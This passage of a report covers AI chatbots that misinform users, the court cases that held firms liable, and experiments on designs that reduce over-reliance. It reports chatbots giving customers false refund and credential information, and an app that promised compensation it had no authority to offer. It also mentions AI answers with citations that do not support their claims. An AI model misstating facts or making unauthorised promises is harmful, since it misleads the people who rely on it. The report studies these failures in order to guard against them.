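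Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 Canadian and, five days later, a return flight for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the two had discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

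The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The customer had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

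Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was on the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Research on search behaviour suggests that few would check, since few people open the links in an AI's answer. The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price, so the false statement had changed Moffatt's decision.

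The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what it said Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total the tribunal used, so the damages seem to be $10 too low. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was using, and Moffatt could prove what the chatbot had said only because of a screenshot.

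In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany similarly treated a chatbot's false answers as the conduct of the beauty company that used it, according to HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray*. The chatbot had falsely described the company's two managing directors as medical specialists. The company said the chatbot worked autonomously, but the court noted that the company had been able to reprogram it after the complaint. A consumer association brought the case under competition law, so it did not have to show that a patient had relied on the answers. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Later in May 2026, a Munich court likewise treated AI overviews in search results as the search company's own content (LG München I, 2026).

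In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells firms that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. The authority, which enforces consumer law, can fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The guidance also tells firms to disclose that an agent is an AI if knowing this might affect people's decisions, as the loan-renewal experiment suggests it can.

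By contrast, a Chinese court ruled for the provider of an AI app. In 2025, a user asked the general-purpose app about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he challenged it, the app promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that under the ruling, an AI's promise doesn't bind its provider, and the provider isn't liable for the AI's error unless the provider was at fault.

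The Chinese and Canadian decisions conflict less than they appear to. The Canadian tribunal awarded a customer compensation for the airline's carelessness about its own fares, rather than enforcing the chatbot's statement as a contract. The Chinese app was answering a question about a university that its developer didn't run, and the developer had never authorised it to offer compensation. A promise of 100,000 yuan from a general chatbot is also much harder to believe than a 90-day refund window on an airline's own website.

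## Design choices that reduce or worsen over-reliance

Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page with the correct refund rule, but Jake Moffatt acted on the chatbot's wrong answer. Many AI products rely on such links to correct their mistakes. Designers can also mark doubtful passages, add explanations, ask people for their own judgement first, or decide which cases should involve AI. Some tests of these choices measured people's decisions, but others measured only their trust in the AI, which can rise for wrong answers as well as right ones.

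### Marking doubtful passages

An LLM writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software can colour a number red when the LLM gave it a low probability, so that readers can check only the few red numbers.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, began by measuring how badly people needed such a warning. Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between two SUVs five times. The better vehicle was the one with the higher score:

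score = cargo space with the seats folded down / total length

Some participants researched the vehicles with a search engine, and others used GPT-3.5, which answered in prose without links. The fifth choice included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the seats up.

| | Search engine | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
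| Correct, first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct, fifth choice | 93% | 47% |

The 47% of LLM users who chose correctly (24 of 51) had all received accurate information from the LLM. The other 27 got a wrong answer, and all of them followed it. The accuracy of the answers depended heavily on how people asked. Of the 30 who made a single query, 23 got a wrong answer, mostly after pasting in the whole question, while all 11 who made at least four queries got accurate figures.

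The paper's statistics imply that only about 29 people used the search engine, although the researchers recruited 90 people in total. If some left because searching was tedious, those who stayed may have been unusually careful. That could explain part of the 46-point gap on the fifth choice, but probably not most of it.

In the second experiment, 120 people made three choices with help from an LLM that was likely to be wrong on the third. One group saw plain text. Another saw red on figures with a probability of 50% or less and green on the rest, and a third saw only the red. On the third choice, 26% of people with plain text were correct, compared with 58% of those with both colours and 53% of those with red alone. On the first two choices, where the LLM was mostly right, the groups did about equally well.

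The colour highlighting worked by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people in the two groups shown highlighting who started by asking the LLM to compare the vehicles outright, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second choice. On the third, 15 of 31 did, so about half still did not, despite the warning.

Spatharioti and colleagues also made asking again unusually useful by giving the LLM the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third choice. A second query usually fixed the error, whereas an ordinary LLM might repeat it. They also picked a case in which the LLM was both wrong and uncertain, so the red appeared where readers needed it.

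False alarms would be more common in everyday use. If 4 of 100 claims are wrong, and the software marks 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones, it will mark about 13 claims, only three of which are wrong. Readers who check several red passages and find no errors may stop checking.

Token probabilities are also an imperfect guide to errors, and training a model on human preferences can make them a worse one. The researchers cite a study by Vasconcelos and co-authors in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the code to which the model had given a low probability. In another study they cite, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance, though the exact wording mattered.

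*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) recommends confidence highlighting and cites this experiment as evidence that highlighting doesn't slow people down. But the follow-up queries that made people more accurate took extra time. Participants also rated their experience slightly lower with the colours (3.7 to 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2), although that difference could be due to chance.

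A warning can lead people to dismiss an answer instead of checking it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and asked how much they trusted each answer. One group saw claims highlighted in orange if other web pages contradicted them, and sometimes in green if they were well supported. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, and people spent about five seconds less on each answer. Participants had no links to open, couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions and were paid the same whatever they answered, so they had little reason to do more than discount what they read.

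According to the paper's abstract, highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no group saw only green highlighting. Trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange highlighting than with both colours. If people saw these two versions about equally often, using both colours barely changed trust.

Highlighting has a more basic limit for summaries, because it can only mark words that are there. If a summary leaves out the contradiction on page 37, highlighting won't show that it is missing. Readers might even assume that a summary with no red highlights is complete.

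### Source links

A link lets readers compare a claim with its source. It also makes an answer look well researched, which can raise trust even if nobody opens the link.

The often-repeated finding that references raise trust even when they are wrong comes from an experiment by Li and Aral, in which 785 people saw the AI's answers with clickable links. For seven of the nine questions, the researchers also prepared a version of the answer with one link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Links raised trust by 0.09 points. Trust was 0.02 points lower for answers with a bad link than for those with only good links, a difference that could be due to chance.

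Links had a tiny effect (*d* ≈ 0.08), given that ratings typically varied by about 1.2 points. The main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A stricter test in the paper's appendix gives *p* = 0.03.

In answers with a bad link, the other links still worked. The experiment therefore shows that people tend to miss one bad link among several. It does not show that they would trust an answer as much if every reference were invented. People who were given links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but there was no sign that they noticed the bad ones.

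*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked ten questions of their own and rated GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10 for trustworthiness. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw false references, which were taken from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer, and these were worse.

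Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation. After adjusting for people's characteristics, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones only about 0.13. According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but that 0.13 difference could be due to chance. Together, the two experiments support the weaker claim that links raise trust slightly and readers often miss a bad one, but plainly irrelevant references may add little or no trust.

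Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), where checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because they already had doubts. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations. But finding an irrelevant citation did not make them trust the chatbot's later answers less.

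Neither experiment measured decisions, and extra trust does no harm when the answer is right. The practical problem is that few people open the links, as in the studies of Google searches. Aral and colleagues recommend linking every important claim to the exact passage that supports it, which would make checking much faster. In the earlier example, a two-minute check was worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 100 minutes. If a precise link cuts the check to ten seconds, that threshold falls to about eight minutes.

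This works only if the passage supports the claim. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which roughly 30% of individual claims from even a leading system had no support in the cited sources. They also found that in 2025 Google's AI answers showed references 92% of the time for most queries, but only 50% of the time for Covid queries, where a wrong answer could be dangerous.

Researchers looking for papers or datasets need the sources themselves, so a summary could serve them mainly as a guide to the results. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested an AI summary that described the top five results and linked to each one. Thirty social scientists and students each searched a social science database for ten minutes with the summary and ten minutes without it. They reported a lower workload with the summary (24 out of 100, compared with 29) and slightly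 higher usefulness, satisfaction and confidence, but none of these four differences was statistically significant.

With 30 participants, the study could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.5 or more, and the largest effect it found was 0.3. There may therefore have been a small benefit or none. Participants opened an average of 3.8 results with the summary and 4.7 without it, but this difference could also be due to chance. The screen showed only the first half of each summary, and participants rarely expanded it. One participant said they wouldn't trust the overview without checking it, "so it feels redundant".

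Schott and colleagues compared having a summary with having none, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the links. They also didn't measure whether people found better documents or noticed errors. They had earlier tested the same LLM on ten other queries, and only five of its summaries were fully correct.

### Explanations

Li and Aral tested the effect of a general explanation of how an AI system works. Before seeing any AI answers, 812 people read a text based on Google's account of how its AI answers work and their pros and cons. The text did not change average trust, but people without a college degree became more willing to share the answers, and people who had never used generative AI trusted them more. The text included the claim that the system could "significantly mitigate" problems such as hallucination, so it may mainly have reassured the people least able to judge that claim.

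Explanations can also give the reasons for a particular answer. Such explanations can raise acceptance without improving accuracy, because an LLM can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, most people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers, which all came with explanations. But the experiment had no version without explanations, so it doesn't show how much they contributed.

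Reasons are more useful when checking them takes less effort than solving the problem. In the bat-and-ball question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. "$1.10 minus $1 leaves ten cents" is plausible but wrong. If the explanation also added up the two prices, a reader would spot the mistake in seconds, because a ten-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together.

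The right kind of explanation depends on where the error is. In the first SUV experiment, the LLM had hidden instructions to show its working, which let people check its arithmetic. But the typical error was in the cargo space measurement, so a reader could have confirmed every step of the calculation and still chosen the wrong car. She needed a source for the measurement to find the error.

Ding and colleagues cite one experiment that found explanations increased trust in an AI and three that found no significant effect. They also point out that people who trust an AI more don't necessarily rely on it more.

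The results may also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews research on AI systems that explain their output. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts who did a realistic version of their own work showed much weaker automation bias, or none.

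The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI. This fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people rejected more wrong answers when they received bonuses and feedback. But the studies with experts used different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of motivation. Wrong advice also misled many of the Pakistani physicians and the radiologists reading mammograms, so expertise and a familiar task don't guarantee protection.

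These studies, like those in Romeo and Conti's review, mainly concern recommendations. Explaining the reasons for a recommendation wouldn't help someone who needs to know what a summary left out. A list of the omitted topics might help, but none of the studies described here tested one.

### Judging first

An organisation can also ask people to record their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they can compare the two and check where they disagree. An early source for this approach is Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To trust or to think* (2021), which Spatharioti and colleagues cite. It concerns "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer and, according to the paper's title, can reduce over-reliance. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, also lists delaying the AI's prediction among the remedies researchers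 have proposed.

Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's could make under-reliance worse. People tend to favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias), and someone who has just written down an answer has a belief to defend. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true. Such overconfident people might ignore a good AI's estimate even more if they had to commit to an answer first.

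The most relevant evidence on AI summaries comes from the Amazon experiment by Wang, Goyal and colleagues. Negative summaries had much less influence on people who had already read the customer reviews and recorded an opinion. This supports showing people the source before the summary, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading the reviews from that of recording an opinion.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophancy experiment, an ordinary chatbot still influenced people who had already said which way they were leaning. Everyone in the experiment stated a leaning first, so it can't show whether stating it made people more resistant.

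Software could also combine the person's judgement with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal formula using both the AI's estimates and participants' probability ratings would have been right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the 74.9% they achieved by dividing the cases between people and the AI. However, participants gave those ratings after seeing the AI's estimate, and ratings made beforehand might contain more independent information. The researchers also warn that people might exaggerate their ratings if they knew a formula would combine them with the AI's.

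Judging first also takes more time. If an asylum official has to read the full transcript and reach a view before opening the summary, the summary no longer saves 23 minutes. An office could instead require this in a random one in ten cases. If the summary saved no time in those cases, the average saving would fall only to about 21 minutes. The office would also learn how often its summaries missed something the official considered important.

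Users may dislike a design that takes extra work and time, even if it makes them more accurate. Spatharioti and colleagues' participants rated their experience with the LLM at 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the slower search engine, even though the LLM had just misled more than half of its users.

### Choosing which cases get AI

An organisation can also avoid some of these problems by deciding, case by case, whether a person or the AI should make the decision. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was designed to find the best division. In its first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with GPT-4o's probability estimate, *x*, on the screen. The researchers used the results to estimate *V*(*x*), the chance that a person who sees the estimate *x* gives the right answer. The rule is to let the AI decide whenever its own chance of being right is higher:

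max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

When the AI's estimate is 0.5, it is no more accurate than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. At estimates below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by copying the AI. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 0.5. The rule gives the AI the cases where it is confident and leaves the uncertain ones to people.

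In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants each judged statements under five policies. The last column of the table shows the average human time per statement, counting statements the AI decided as zero seconds.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in every case | No AI estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, in every case | The AI's exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
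| People, in every case | One of three rough estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people | No AI estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's exact estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people improved accuracy by 2.6 points over showing people every estimate, and more than halved the time people spent. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. People still improved on the accuracy of the AI alone, which would have been right 73.3% of the time. The earlier study of radiologists similarly concluded that a case should usually go to either the AI or a person.

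Rough estimates worked as well as exact ones. This suggests that simple warnings such as red and green highlighting might also work, though the rough estimates participants saw were percentages (24%, 57% or 81%) rather than colours.

The main drawback of this policy is that nobody reviews the cases the AI decides, which would be unacceptable for an asylum claim. If people must make every decision, showing them the AI's estimate each time worked best in this experiment. Hiding confident estimates to keep people alert, as one might propose based on Dell'Acqua's model, would not have helped. People worked less when the AI was confident, but they gained more from its information than they lost by putting in less effort.

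The rule also needs estimates that match how often the AI is right. The researchers could adjust GPT-4o's estimates because they had thousands of statements with known answers, but an employer has no known answers for applicants it never hired.

The best division of cases between people and AI changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The rule assigned people far fewer cases than before, though still a substantial share, and the combined accuracy was only negligibly higher than the AI's alone. The calculation assumes that people would respond to an estimate from the newer model as they did to the same estimate from GPT-4o, but they might come to trust a better model more.

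A summary has no probability attached, so the rule can't be applied to it directly. An office could instead have two LLMs summarise each document, and have a person read the full document when the summaries point to different decisions. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the summaries differed in this way for about a quarter of the financial documents. This would focus human reading on documents where the choice of LLM mattered. Like the audit, it would miss any caveat that both LLMs left out.

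### Comparing the tested measures

The table includes measures described in earlier sections. The last column rates the evidence for the effect in that row, which isn't always an effect on decisions.

| Measure | Study and setting | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark doubtful figures | Spatharioti and colleagues, choices between SUVs | When the LLM erred, correct choices rose from 26% to 53–58% | Moderate: randomised, but asking again usually fixed the error |
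| Add source links | Li and Aral, answers to search queries | Trust rose by 0.09 points out of seven | Moderate for trust, none for decisions |
| Explain how the AI works | Li and Aral, answers to search queries | No change in average trust | Good for trust, none for decisions |
| Show reviews before the summary | Wang, Goyal and colleagues, Amazon products | Effect of a negative summary fell from about 1.5 to 0.6 points | Moderate: randomised, but with extreme summaries |
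| Let the AI decide confident cases | Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checking | Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 74.9% | Strong for this task |
| Tell the summariser to keep context | Lee and colleagues, company filings | Flip rate fell from 31.5% to 21.2% | Moderate: LLMs made the decisions |
| Audit two summaries | Lee and colleagues, company filings | Flip rate fell from 31.5% to 19.5% | Moderate: the gain over the context instruction could be chance |
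| Tell the summariser to avoid bias | Alessa and colleagues, reviews and interviews | Framing shifts changed by less than one point | Moderate: small, older models |
| Move the summary down the page | Xu, Dash and colleagues, imitation search page | Slightly less influence on attitudes | Moderate: significant only for harm summaries |
| Pay for accuracy and give feedback | Shaw and Nave, trick questions | People rejected 42% of wrong answers instead of 20% | Good, but for both measures together |
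| Take over from an AI agent early | Wang, Zhu and colleagues, customer service | Fewer repeat contacts than after emotional escalations | Weak: no random assignment of timing |
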